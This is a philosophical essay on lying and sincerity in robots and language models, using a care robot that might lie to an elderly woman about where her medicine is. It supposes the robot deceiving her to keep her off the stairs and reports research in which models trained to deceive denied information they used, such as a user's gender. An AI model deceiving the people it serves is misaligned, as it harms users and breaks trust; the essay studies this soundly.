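# What a robot must believe and intend in order to avoid lying knowingly

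## What lying is, and four ways a machine can fail to lie

On the most widely accepted definition, lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes and intends, regardless of harm or motive. In the fourth century, Augustine described the liar as a man who "has one thing in his mind and utters another in words" and said his fault lay in the wish to deceive, as van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge recount in *Editors' Review and Introduction* (2020), a survey of research on lying.

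Hardly anyone doubts that people have beliefs and intentions, but it is less clear whether robots and chatbots do. They sometimes give false answers to questions about things such as medicines and bookings. Whether any of those answers is a lie depends on whether the machine has states that deserve to be called beliefs and intentions. Likewise, a robot that never lies may be holding back from lies it recognises, or it may be unable to lie.

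### The four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks the traditional definition into four conditions, each of them necessary.

To lie, the speaker has to make a statement, in words or in some other conventional sign. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but she has not lied, because she has stated nothing. A nod in answer to a question does count as a statement, because convention gives it a meaning. The speaker also has to believe that the statement is false, a condition that philosophers call untruthfulness. Sophie, who knows that she has homework, tells Nicole that she got none today. This is a lie even if Nicole doesn't believe her, because the definition concerns what Sophie believes and intends.

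On the traditional definition, a speaker can lie only to someone he is addressing. Mickey and Danny believe that the FBI is listening to their telephone call, and Mickey tells Danny that "the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" in order to fool the agents. He is trying to deceive the agents, but he does not lie to them, because he is not speaking to them. The speaker must also intend the addressee to believe the statement itself. When the servant Igor tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", and means him to gather only that the visit is inconvenient, Igor says something he believes false without lying. He is using a polite code that he expects the visitor to know.

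Each condition has critics. Some philosophers hold that lying needs no intention to deceive, and a definition common in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, leaves the intention out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), for example, counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. The traditional wording also covers only persons. Asking whether a robot could meet the four conditions is more useful than concluding from that wording that a robot cannot lie because it isn't a person.

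### Lies that are true, honest statements that are false

None of the four conditions requires the statement to be false. Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" gives an example. Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner, and his guards want to know where his comrade Ramón Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris has moved to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, since he believed his statement was false and intended the guards to believe it. Yet he did not deceive them about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true.

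More often, a speaker says something false that he believes. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he wrongly believes it, he has passed on a mistake but has not lied. He is sincere, because he says only what he believes, but not truthful, which would require saying only what is true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar line for AI. A system that states what it "believes" to be false is dishonest, while one that states a falsehood it assesses as true is incompetent. Where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true, or whether it assesses anything, the document treats honesty as having no operational definition.

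Ordinary speakers mostly accept that a true statement can be a lie, and they apply the word to robots. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, analysed 333 people's answers to a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want visitors, and he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. When the statement was false, 92 per cent said Ken lied, whether he was human or robot. In another version, the manager had slipped out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. Even then, 75 per cent said the human lied and 64 per cent said the robot did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 20 per cent thought Ken had actually deceived the guest. Because Kneer told participants what the robot thought, the result shows how people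 use the word "lie" once they accept that a robot has a belief, but not whether any real robot has one.

### Hana's medicine

Suppose that a woman named Hana lives with a care robot. This morning the robot put her medicine in the kitchen drawer, and later it moved the medicine to a cabinet upstairs. Hana asks whether her medicine is in the kitchen drawer. The robot wants her to stay off the stairs. It has four options:

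- (a) "It is in the drawer."
- (b) "I put it in the drawer this morning."
- (c) "It is upstairs, let me fetch it."
- (d) It can say nothing.

Reply (a) is a lie if the robot believes the medicine is upstairs and intends Hana to believe it is in the drawer. Reply (b) is true but out of date. If the robot chooses it so that Hana will infer the medicine is still there, it is misleading but not a lie. Reply (c) is sincere, but it also gives Hana no reason to climb the stairs. Silence is not a lie, because lying requires a statement. The exception is when Hana and the robot have agreed beforehand that silence means yes.

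All of this assumes that the robot "believes" and "wants" things. To believe something is to take it to be true, which a person can do without thinking about it at the time. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) proposed ascribing beliefs to a machine when they help to explain or predict what it does. The beliefs should arise from its observations, fit together reasonably well, and lead to actions that serve its goals. By that standard, the care robot believes that the medicine is upstairs if it recorded the move and drives to the upstairs cabinet whenever it has to fetch a dose. McCarthy would also count a machine's assertions among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying. If the robot says "It is in the drawer" and then goes upstairs for the medicine, a belief that the medicine is in the cabinet, together with a goal of deceiving,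 explains its behaviour better than a belief that it is in the drawer.

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot might have a credence of 0.97 that the medicine is upstairs, allowing a small chance that a visitor has moved it since. At 0.5 it would have no belief either way, and saying "It is in the drawer" would be a bluff. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues distinguish lying from bluffing by noting that only the liar is surprised when the statement turns out to be true.

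An intention is a commitment to bringing something about. According to Kneer, most scholars agree that doing something intentionally requires wanting the result and having some awareness of producing it. Expecting a result is not enough. For example, the robot may foresee that speaking will wake the dog without aiming to wake it. Reply (a) is different because the robot means to keep Hana off the stairs by giving her a false belief.

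That involves nested belief, a belief about a belief. The robot may believe that Hana believes that the medicine is in the drawer. It can be wrong about her belief even if it is right about where the medicine is, for instance if Hana watched it carry the box upstairs. People's nested beliefs can be wrong in the same way. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues imagine that Alice and Carol each know that Bob is not a spy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Alice tells Carol that he is a spy. Carol still knows that he is not, but she now wrongly believes that Alice thinks he is.

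### Four machines that do not lie

Non-mendacity means not lying, for whatever reason. A non-mendacious machine can still be wrong or mislead people, and some machines meet this standard very easily.

A machine can fail to lie because it has no beliefs. If the thermometer on Hana's wall sticks at 20 degrees while the room freezes, she may form a false belief, but the thermometer has not lied. This seems to hold even by McCarthy's standard for belief. He argued, partly as a provocation, that even a thermostat believes the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. But a thermostat acts on its state by switching the heating, whereas a thermometer does nothing with its reading. McCarthy also ascribed no beliefs about beliefs to the thermostat, so it could hardly aim to make anyone believe anything. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI speech, defines an honest system as one that avoids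 asserting anything it does not believe, and concedes that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially meets this definition.

Some critics put all present AI in the same position as the thermometer. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) maintains that current systems can neither lie nor con anyone, because a lie requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. Cooney and colleagues investigate the question model by model. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise; it may instead have come to believe the claim or acquired a conditioned reflex. In seven existing families of models trained to behave deceptively, they found little evidence of beliefs that contradicted the models' statements. They then trained their own models, including one that treated its user as female. It stated in its written reasoning that the user was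 female and used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when the user asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Information that shapes both a translation and a denial looks a good deal like a belief by McCarthy's standard, so the claim that no current system can lie is too strong. *Truthful AI* avoids the dispute by redefining an AI "lie" as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. That may suit a regulator, who cares about the harm, but it leaves out the beliefs and intentions that make lying a distinct act.

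A scripted device makes statements, but only ones its makers have checked. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, worked this way. Its software classified what the user typed and chose a matching conversation composed by human writers (Woebot Health, 2024). According to Scientific American, clinicians had approved every response in advance. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the app closed in 2025, as the field turned to systems that generate their own replies.

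Suppose a scripted device in Hana's kitchen is set to say "Your medicine is in the drawer". A nurse checked the sentence this morning, but it is false by the time the device plays it in the afternoon. The device has not lied, because it has no belief about where the medicine is. If its makers had written the sentence to deceive Hana, they would have been lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one person can lie to another through an intermediary that is not a person.

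A robot's own beliefs start to matter with a sincerity filter, a rule that blocks every sentence the robot believes false. The robot compares "It is in the drawer" with its own record of where the medicine is, finds a conflict and discards the sentence. Replies (b) and (c) pass. The filter can stop all lies without a listener model, which represents what Hana believes and how a reply would change it, because every lie is a statement that the speaker believes false. But it also blocks statements that the robot believes false and that aren't lies, such as a line about a talking wolf in a fairy tale Hana has asked for.

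The remaining robot recognises a possible lie and leaves it out for that reason. While planning its answer, it considers saying "It is in the drawer", which would keep Hana off the stairs. It recognises that it believes the sentence is false and that the plan works only if Hana believes it, so it classifies the sentence as a lie and drops it. A robot that dropped the same sentence to save battery power would not be avoiding a lie. McCarthy suggested that a machine's output is a deliberate action if different intentions would have led to a different output, and a similar test works for an omission. This robot would have said "It is in the drawer" if the medicine had been there. It would also tell Hana about the talking wolf, because it doesn't intend her to believe in him. Like the robot with the filter, it could still give reply (b), because a misleading truth is not a lie.

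Only this robot avoids lying knowingly in the full sense. On the traditional definition nobody lies by accident, so "knowingly" describes the avoiding rather than the lying. The robot with the filter knows, at most, that it is holding back a sentence it believes false. To know that it is holding back a lie, a robot must also represent how it would be trying to influence Hana's beliefs by saying the sentence.

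Whether a computer can have that kind of knowledge about itself is disputed. *Lying, computers and self-awareness* (2020) argues that computers cannot lie insofar as they are Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a device that manipulates symbols by fixed rules. The paper locates the problem in representing the machine's knowledge that it is lying. If that is right, a robot built on an ordinary computer could not recognise its own lies, and it would deserve about as much credit as the thermometer for never lying knowingly. Kneer sees no major obstacle, because a machine with states that carry information can also have states about those states, such as taking a certain content to be false. McCarthy, too, was willing to ascribe introspective beliefs to a program, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. For McCarthy, "I believe this sentence false, and I would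 be saying it so that Hana believes it" would be a longer belief of the same kind.

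## Why avoiding lies seems to require representing what the listener is meant to believe

A robot that drops "It is in the drawer" because the sentence is a lie has to recognise more than that the sentence is false. A short argument explains what else it has to recognise:

1. To lie is to state something one believes false, intending the addressee to believe it.
2. To avoid a kind of act knowingly, an agent must be able to tell which of its options would be acts of that kind.
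3. The same words, equally disbelieved, can be a lie or not, depending on what the speaker wants the addressee to believe.
4. So a robot that knowingly avoids lying must represent its own intention, including the belief it intends the listener to form.

Philosophers have criticized the definition at the start of this argument for about twenty years. A more practical objection to the conclusion is that a robot could refuse to say anything it believes false without ever thinking about its listener.

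### The same words, with and without a lie

The servant Igor does not lie when he uses "Madam is not at home" as a polite code. If he wanted the visitor to think she had gone out, he would be lying, even though his words and his belief about where she is would be the same. Comparing the sentence with the facts therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The code also works only if the visitor knows it, since a foreigner who did not know the custom would conclude that she was out.

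Irony depends on the listener in the same way. Suppose it is pouring and the robot tells Hana, "Lovely day for a walk." If she is standing at the window, the robot can expect her to take it as a joke. The same sentence is a lie if she is in bed with the curtains drawn and the robot wants to coax her into getting dressed.

On the traditional definition, even a joke can be a lie. David, a con artist in a shabby bar, says "Yeah, I am a billionaire. That's why I am in this dive", hoping his victim will take him for a billionaire in disguise. Some philosophers deny that David lies. They think that a liar has to assert something, that is, put it forward in earnest as true, and that a joke asserts nothing. This dispute doesn't affect Igor's case, because if he wants the visitor to believe that Madam is out, he is asserting it.

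### Lies without an intention to deceive

The traditional definition has more trouble with lies that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. In one of the philosopher Thomas Carson's examples, a student has cheated in an exam. The dean has overwhelming evidence but fears lawsuits, so he punishes only students who confess. The student knows this and says, "I did not cheat." In another, an investigator has a video showing that Bill witnessed a murder, but the murderer has threatened to kill Bill if he admits it, so Bill says he saw no murder.

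Philosophers call these bald-faced lies, because speaker and hearer both know the speaker is lying. Viebahn gives two reasons in *What does it take to tell a lie?* for thinking Bill has no intention to deceive. Bill speaks to save his life, so any deception would be a side effect. He also knows the investigator knows the truth, and he cannot rationally intend what he takes to be impossible. Yet most philosophers who write about the case say Bill lies. If they are right, a robot could not find all its possible lies by checking which false beliefs it wants to produce.

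Without the intention to deceive, a definition needs some other way to separate lies from jokes, irony and fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals:

- For Roy Sorensen, lying is asserting what one does not believe. A sentence can count as an assertion if someone with nothing else to go on might believe it.
- For Carson, a liar says something false that he believes to be false or probably false, in a setting where saying it amounts to guaranteeing that it is true.
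- For Don Fallis, a liar says something he believes false and intends to break the conversational rule against communicating falsehoods.
- For Andreas Stokke, a liar says something he believes false and proposes to make it common ground. A claim is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the conversation's purposes, and believes that the others do too.

These definitions may not cover the cases that prompted them. Carson himself holds that guaranteeing a claim makes sense only when inviting someone to believe it. The student is not inviting the dean to believe anything, so he may not be guaranteeing anything either. Stokke's proposal has a different problem. Two guests at a party may go along with calling someone "the man drinking a martini" when both know his glass holds something else. If common ground can include such a pretence, adding to it looks too weak to count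 as asserting. If common ground requires more than pretence, the student may not be proposing to add anything to it.

Defenders of the traditional definition have two main replies. Ishani Maitra argues that the student isn't lying because he is only acting as if he were making an assertion. Viebahn answers that the dean could sensibly ask "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", which would be out of place if the student were merely playing a part. Jennifer Lackey accepts that the student lies, but argues that he is also being deceptive because he conceals the confession the dean needs. Her definition requires a liar to intend to be deceptive, and concealing information is enough. Fallis (2015) replies that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible understanding of the word. Lackey's notion of deception does seem too broad, since a student who refused to answer would also be withholding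 a confession, and few people would call his refusal deceptive.

Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, looks for cases in which the speaker wants to conceal nothing from the person he addresses. In one, a murderer called Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio tells them, "Tony definitely isn't in my house." He knows that his nose grows when he lies, and that the police know this but Tony does not. He wants the police to see his nose and work out where Tony is. In a more realistic version, a bar owner called Artie wrongly believes that he blushes whenever he lies and only then. He tells the police that Tony did not commit a murder, hoping they will see him blush and conclude that Tony did.

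Experiments give these cases some support. According to Viebahn, studies published in 2016 and 2017 found that ordinary people called bald-faced lies "lies" but also thought that those telling them intended to deceive. When Krstić and Alex Wiegmann asked about Pinocchio, however, a clear majority said both that he lied and that he did not intend to deceive the police. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports that scholars increasingly agree that lying does not require an intention to deceive.

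The dispute continues partly because some of the supposed examples may involve deception after all. Krstić (2023) argues in *Lying* that many of them involve a hidden, indirect intention to deceive, such as by maintaining a false belief. *Lying and oblique intention* (2024) rejects both this reading of the cases and the idea of indirect intention behind it. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) defend the traditional view by arguing that a genuine bald-faced liar intends to deceive at least some of his hearers. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024) replies that someone can lie to an institution to manipulate it without deceiving anyone. The cheating student may be doing this, since he needs a denial on record and doesn't care who believes it.

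Pinocchio makes a good case against requiring an intention to deceive, so the argument about robots should not depend on that requirement. It does not need to, because stating something already involves an intention about the hearer's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a commonly accepted definition of stating by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. The speaker must believe that his words have a standard use, in some language, for expressing a certain claim. He must also intend the hearer to believe that he meant to use them in that way. The student does not expect the dean to think him innocent, but he wants the dean to understand "I did not cheat" in its ordinary sense.

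Some philosophers go further and hold that anyone who asserts something must intend to give the hearer a reason to believe it. Harris (2020) defends an account of communication based on the speaker's intentions against Stokke's argument from bald-faced lies. Krstić (2025), in *On the connection between lying, asserting, and intending to cause beliefs*, denies that assertion requires this intention. In one of his examples, an aide tells her boss that refugees benefit the American economy more than they cost it. She believes this but knows that nothing she says will persuade him. She can hardly intend to give him a reason to believe it, yet she is plainly asserting it. The example is convincing, but it does not affect Chisholm and Feehan's definition of stating, because the aide still wants her boss to understand which claim she is making.

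The intention involved in stating something isn't enough to identify a lie, because an ironic remark is also a statement. If lying requires no intention to deceive, a robot must be able to tell whether it is saying a sentence in earnest. On several accounts, this too involves the listener. Stokke's common ground includes what the parties believe about one another, and on Viebahn's definition a liar intends to communicate a claim to someone and commits himself to it. The robot would then have to represent "Hana will take me to be vouching for this" rather than "Hana will believe the medicine is in the drawer."

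### A rule that ignores the listener

The sincerity filter, which blocks anything the robot believes is false, stops every lie without a model of the listener. It works whether or not lying requires an intention to deceive, because even bald-faced liars, who don't intend to deceive, say things they believe are false.

The filter shows that one step of the argument is too strong. A forager who cannot tell deadly mushrooms from harmless ones, and therefore eats no wild mushrooms, knows that he avoids the deadly ones. Similarly, a robot could in principle know that it never lies without being able to tell which of its discarded sentences would have been lies. (Whether a machine can have such knowledge about itself is a separate problem.) But the forager cannot reject a particular mushroom on the grounds that it is deadly, and a robot with only a filter likewise cannot reject a particular sentence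 on the grounds that it is a lie.

The forager's rule makes him pass up harmless mushrooms, and the filter similarly blocks harmless statements. The table shows the results of applying the filter to the literal meaning of eight sentences the care robot might say.

| Case | What the robot says | What it believes, and what it wants | Lie on the traditional definition? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
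| Plain lie | "It is in the drawer." | The medicine is upstairs. It wants Hana to think it is in the drawer. | Yes | Blocks it, rightly |
| Irony | "Lovely day for a walk." | It is pouring. It wants Hana, at the window, to hear a joke. | No | Blocks it, wrongly |
| Fiction | "The wolf said good evening." | There is no such wolf. It wants Hana to enjoy the story. | No | Blocks it, wrongly |
| Polite formula | "Hana is not at home." | She is upstairs. It wants the salesman, who knows the phrase, to gather that she does not want visitors. | No | Blocks it, wrongly |
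| Bald-faced lie | "I did not drop the bottle." | It dropped the bottle in front of Hana. It wants a denial on record and doesn't expect her to believe it. | No, but a lie for Sorensen, Fallis and Stokke, and by intent for Carson | Blocks it, wrongly only if the traditional definition is right |
| Double bluff | "It is upstairs." | The medicine is upstairs. It wants Hana, who distrusts it, to look in the drawer. | No | Lets it through, and Hana may form a false belief |
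| Misleading truth | "I put it in the drawer this morning." | It has since moved the medicine. It wants Hana to think it is still there. | No | Lets it through, and Hana may form a false belief |
| Guess | "It is in the drawer." | Its credence is 0.5. It wants Hana to believe the sentence. | No, but a lie if lack of belief is enough | Lets it through |

The harm done by wrongly blocking sentences depends on the robot's job. A warehouse robot can do without irony and fairy tales, but a companion for an old woman who likes stories would be much worse without them. The companion would also have to give up figures of speech. Viebahn discusses a gardener who has had a terrible crop and says, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears." Many philosophers think she is lying about her crop. The filter would block her sentence, but it would also block the same sentence from a gardener with an excellent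 crop, because it is literally false in both cases.

Engineers could stop the guess without a listener model by tightening the filter to block everything the robot does not positively believe. The robot would then have to say "It may be in the drawer" rather than "It is in the drawer." According to Marsili, philosophers disagree about how confident a speaker must be that a statement is false before it counts as insincere. On one proposal, the speaker only has to lack the belief that it is true. On the one Marsili favours, the speaker must be more confident that it is false than that it is true. The stricter filter would be safe on either view. However, Krstić (2023), in *Lying to others, lying to yourself, and literal self-deception*, defends the unusual view that people can lie by asserting what they confidently believe is true. If so, some lies would pass even the stricter filter.

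No such adjustment detects the double bluff, because the robot fully believes what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel said Pinsk to make him believe Minsk, and he knows Pavel really is going to Pinsk. If that was Pavel's aim, he tried to deceive Trofim with a true and sincere statement. The misleading truth about the drawer goes undetected for the same reason, and either it or the double bluff could send Hana to the wrong place for her medicine.

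A filter that checks only sentences might even let lies through if lying does not require language. Suppose Hana asks where her medicine is, and the robot shows her yesterday's photograph of it in the drawer as if it were today's. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, because the robot has stated nothing. Viebahn would probably count it as one. He discusses a son who sends his mother yesterday's picture of himself at school to make her think he is there now. When he and Wiegmann tested comparable cases, participants rated the lies told with pictures no differently from lies told in words. To extend the filter to photographs, engineers would have to work out what Hana is meant to believe from a photograph, and they could not do that from the photograph alone.

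Comparing a sentence with the robot's beliefs can also be hard. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, imagines that Sue sees a man with beach gear on the bus and decides that he is skipping work. Later she tells her boss that her rival Tom has skipped work to go to the beach, although she has just seen Tom in his office. The man on the bus was Tom, but Sue doesn't know that. In a sense, she believes of Tom exactly what she told her boss, yet she is clearly lying. A robot that kept two unconnected records of one person could be in a similar position, and its filter would let a lie through if it checked the sentence against the wrong record.

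### When a robot needs a listener model

Engineers could label stories and jokes as settings where the filter doesn't apply, so that the robot can say false things in them. This works well for a robot that only reads aloud from printed books, but less well for one that makes up its own stories and also has plans for Hana. Suppose she interrupts the tale to ask where her medicine is, and the robot has the wolf reply, "In the kitchen drawer, as always", so that she will look there. The label lets the sentence through, although on the traditional definition it is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives human parallels, such as a novelist who wants readers to take an invented story for a true one in disguise.

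To close the gap, the robot would have to suspend story mode whenever it wanted Hana to believe one of the wolf's lines, which it could do only by checking what it was trying to make her believe. A defender of the filter can fairly reply that many robots don't choose their words to affect anyone's beliefs. A label is enough for those robots, and on the traditional definition they couldn't lie anyway, since they don't intend anyone to believe anything. The difficulty arises with robots that plan what people will believe.

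Even then, the robot may not need to know much about its listener. A robot answering the telephone can lie to a stranger, and recognise the lie, without estimating what the stranger believed before the call. To recognise it, the robot has to find in its own plan the aim of making the caller believe that Hana is out, and compare that aim with its record that she is upstairs. It must therefore be able to represent a belief as something it aims to bring about, which a filter cannot do. This leaves open what it is to intend a belief. If the robot's sentence is a polite formula, the robot also has to expect the caller to know the formula.

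A robot can avoid lying altogether without a model of the listener. But if it is to tell stories and make jokes while refusing to lie, it must represent what it wants the listener to believe when it plans its words, and have some idea of how the listener will take them. It needs the same abilities to reject a sentence because it is a lie. If lying requires no intention to deceive, the robot must instead represent whether it is speaking in earnest and whether the listener will understand it that way.

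The robot needs much more to avoid deceiving Hana with true statements. To see that "I put it in the drawer this morning" will mislead her, it must predict that she will assume nobody has moved the medicine since. Whether she assumes this depends on what she already believes, including about the robot. If she distrusts the robot, even "It is upstairs" may send her to the drawer, and the robot could foresee this only by representing her distrust.

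## The robot's own beliefs: what it must hold true to be sincere

Even the sincerity filter, which ignores the listener, has to compare each sentence with something the robot believes. In a simple robot, that could be an entry in a belief base, a store of sentences the robot treats as true. The care robot's belief base might contain "medicine: upstairs cabinet". Engineers can read such a store and define sincerity exactly, as stating only what is in the base or follows from it. But naming a file "beliefs" doesn't make its entries beliefs. If the robot plans its trips from another map and never consults the entry, the entry is no more a belief than the reading on Hana's thermometer.

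A belief could also be a credence that guides action. Suppose a bet gains r points if the medicine is in the drawer and loses one point if it isn't. A robot that maximises its expected points should take the bet when its credence is above 1/(r + 1). If it accepts the bet when r is 4 but refuses it when r is 2, it acts as if its credence were between 0.20 and 0.33, even if its memory contains no such number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use bets of this kind to work out what language models believe.

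An observer can also ascribe beliefs from outside, as McCarthy did. *Truthful AI* suggests that these beliefs should both predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour.

In a well-built robot, all these methods give the same answer. When they differ, Hana would want the answer the robot acts on, because she is asking so that she knows where to look.

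### Truthful, honest and undeluded

*Truthful AI* defines three properties of an AI system. Each is a conditional that has to hold for every sentence S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Honesty in this sense is the same as sincerity. An honest and undeluded robot must also be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Every other combination of being honest or not, deluded or not, and truthful or not is possible, as the table shows for a robot that makes a single statement.

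| Where the medicine is | What the robot believes | What it says | Truthful | Honest | Undeluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs | It is upstairs. | "It is upstairs." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upstairs | It is upstairs, and today is Monday (in fact it is Tuesday). | "It is upstairs." | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the drawer | Nothing either way | "It is in the drawer." | Yes | No | Yes |
| In the drawer | It is upstairs. | "It is in the drawer." | Yes | No | No |
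| In the drawer | It is upstairs. | "It is upstairs." | No | Yes | No |
| Upstairs | It is upstairs. | "It is in the drawer." | No | No | Yes |
| In the bathroom | It is upstairs. | "It is in the drawer." | No | No | No |

The lucky guess in the third row is not a lie, but it isn't honest either, so honesty requires more than not lying. A robot avoids lying if it never states what it believes is false, but to be honest it must believe everything it states.

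*Truthful AI* counts a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, because hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong. It calls a system honest only if it is honest every time, a standard that engineers may be able to meet. It still recommends that regulators aim for truthfulness, because checking it doesn't require finding out what a system believes, and a system cannot pass the check by coming to believe whatever it benefits from saying.

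### What to say when unsure

If the robot is 97% confident that the medicine is upstairs, it can simply say "It is upstairs." If it is only 60% confident, the same words would suggest more confidence than it has. *Truthful AI* notes that, for this reason, a statement can be unacceptable even when it is more likely true than false.

No single level of confidence makes a plain statement acceptable in every case, but the harm an error would do gives some guidance. Suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and silence does neither. Answering then does more good than harm on average only if the robot's credence is above k/(k + 1). For Hana's slippers, k might be 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, while for her medicine it might be 19, which gives 0.95. This calculation shows when an answer is worth giving, which is not quite the same as when the robot believes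 it. A robot that is 55 per cent sure about the slippers would help Hana by answering, but it should say that it is unsure.

Disbelief needs a threshold too. If the robot believes a sentence when its credence is at least 0.95, a natural threshold for disbelief is 0.05 or less, because the robot then believes the opposite. But on the account Marsili favours, a plain statement is insincere at any credence below 0.5. So if the robot says "It is in the drawer" with a credence of 0.3, philosophers could disagree about whether it is lying.

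The robot can avoid this problem by choosing weaker words. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, describe a scale of commitment that runs from a plain statement through "must" to "might". If the robot says "It must be in the drawer", it tells Hana that it thinks the drawer is the likely place but doesn't know. This is why someone watching the rain through a window doesn't say "It must be raining." "It might be in the drawer" means only that this is possible. At a credence of 0.8 the robot could say "It must be in the drawer, but I haven't looked", and at 0.5 it could say "It might be."

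A hedged statement can still be insincere. If the robot is certain that the medicine is upstairs, it cannot sincerely say "It might be in the drawer", because it has ruled the drawer out. Stating a probability can also convey too much confidence. *Truthful AI* gives the example of someone who claims to have considered all the evidence and announces that God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist. A robot that has barely looked for the medicine should say so, rather than just telling Hana there is a 60 per cent chance it is in the drawer.

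### Twenty sincere answers

Suppose the robot answers twenty questions in a day, with a credence of 0.95 in each answer. If its credences match how often it is right, and its errors are independent, the chance that all twenty answers are true is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. On average, one answer is false. The robot will probably say something false that day, but it won't have lied, and if a credence of 0.95 is enough for belief, all twenty answers are sincere.

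The preface paradox is a version of this puzzle. An author believes every sentence in her book, but apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain. The robot faces the same difficulty if Hana asks in the evening, "Was everything you told me today true?" Its credence in "Yes" would be only 0.36, so on Marsili's account that answer would be insincere. A sincere answer would be "Probably not all of it." A robot with a plain belief base would wrongly answer "Yes", because all twenty sentences are in its base and it follows from them that everything it said was true.

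If errors in the twenty answers are independent, the robot would need a credence of about 0.997 in each to be 95 per cent sure that all are true. If the errors are not independent and its credence in each answer is 0.95, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. That chance would be near 0.95 if the main risk were a single camera fault that would make every answer false.

### Errors, negligence and guesses

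Suppose a visitor moved Hana's medicine to the bathroom while the robot was charging in another room. If the robot then says "It is upstairs", it makes an ordinary error, because all its evidence indicated that the medicine was upstairs.

Now suppose the robot's camera filmed the visitor, and the robot answered without checking the recording. It is still sincere, but its answer is what *Truthful AI* calls a negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whoever judges the case should consider what information the system had, how well AI at the time could understand the subject, and what standards of evidence apply, but not why the system made the statement. As AI improves, mistakes that used to be excusable will count as negligent.

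A bluff at a credence of 0.5 is not an error, because the robot has no belief to be mistaken about. It is probably negligent, though, since the robot could tell that it didn't know. Most lies would be negligent too, because a robot that believes a sentence is false usually has evidence against it. A ban on negligent falsehoods would therefore cover lies, bluffs and careless mistakes, which makes it less useful to an engineer repairing the robot, because these faults need different repairs. A robot that forgot to check its recording needs a better search routine, while one that wanted to keep Hana off the stairs has to stop pursuing that goal by deceiving her.

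### When a language model does the talking

Robots now often speak through a language model, so we could look for a robot's beliefs in its own records or in the model. *Truthful AI* compares such a system to a company whose spokesperson believes what she tells the public, although her colleagues know it is false. We might say the company lied even though she did not. Similarly, the robot's records could show that Hana's medicine is upstairs, while the language model tells her it is in the kitchen drawer because people often keep medicines there.

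Many philosophers doubt that the model believes anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call this doubt the attitudes objection to machine assertion. A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone asserts nothing, and neither do ants that happen to spell out the sentence in the sand. According to the objection, a speaker can assert something only if it can believe or disbelieve it and can form intentions. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that a machine makes assertions only in an impoverished sense, because the concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something" that may or may not reflect one's beliefs.

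*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) bases a similar objection on how developers train these models. A model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper argues that any beliefs the model has are about which tokens tend to occur together, not about medicines or drawers. But the task a system learns does not determine what the system comes to represent in order to do the task well. For example, a system that has to predict the next word in a set of directions would do better if it represented the route.

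Giannakidou and Mari argue that ChatGPT cannot lie because it cannot judge what is true. It has no contact with the world, so it cannot check a sentence against it, and the closest it could come to a concept of truth is whatever occurs most often in its data. The argument is weaker against a robot that can open a drawer and look inside, provided that its camera input affects the language model's output. Giannakidou and Mari add that ChatGPT lacks the personal preferences and private beliefs that also shape human judgment. By their own account, however, these play no role in judging simple matters of fact, such as whether someone has read *War and Peace*. A robot would hardly need them to judge whether a box is in a drawer.

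Some philosophers explain chatbots' apparent assertions without granting that chatbots have beliefs. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's proposal that a machine speaks for someone else, like a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. They object that a chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, since no person chose its words. A care company could take that position, but only by endorsing whatever its robot says. Fintan Mallory suggests that users are playing make-believe with the chatbot. Williams and Bayne reply that this treats chatbots like calculators, although chatbots can explain and defend what they have said.

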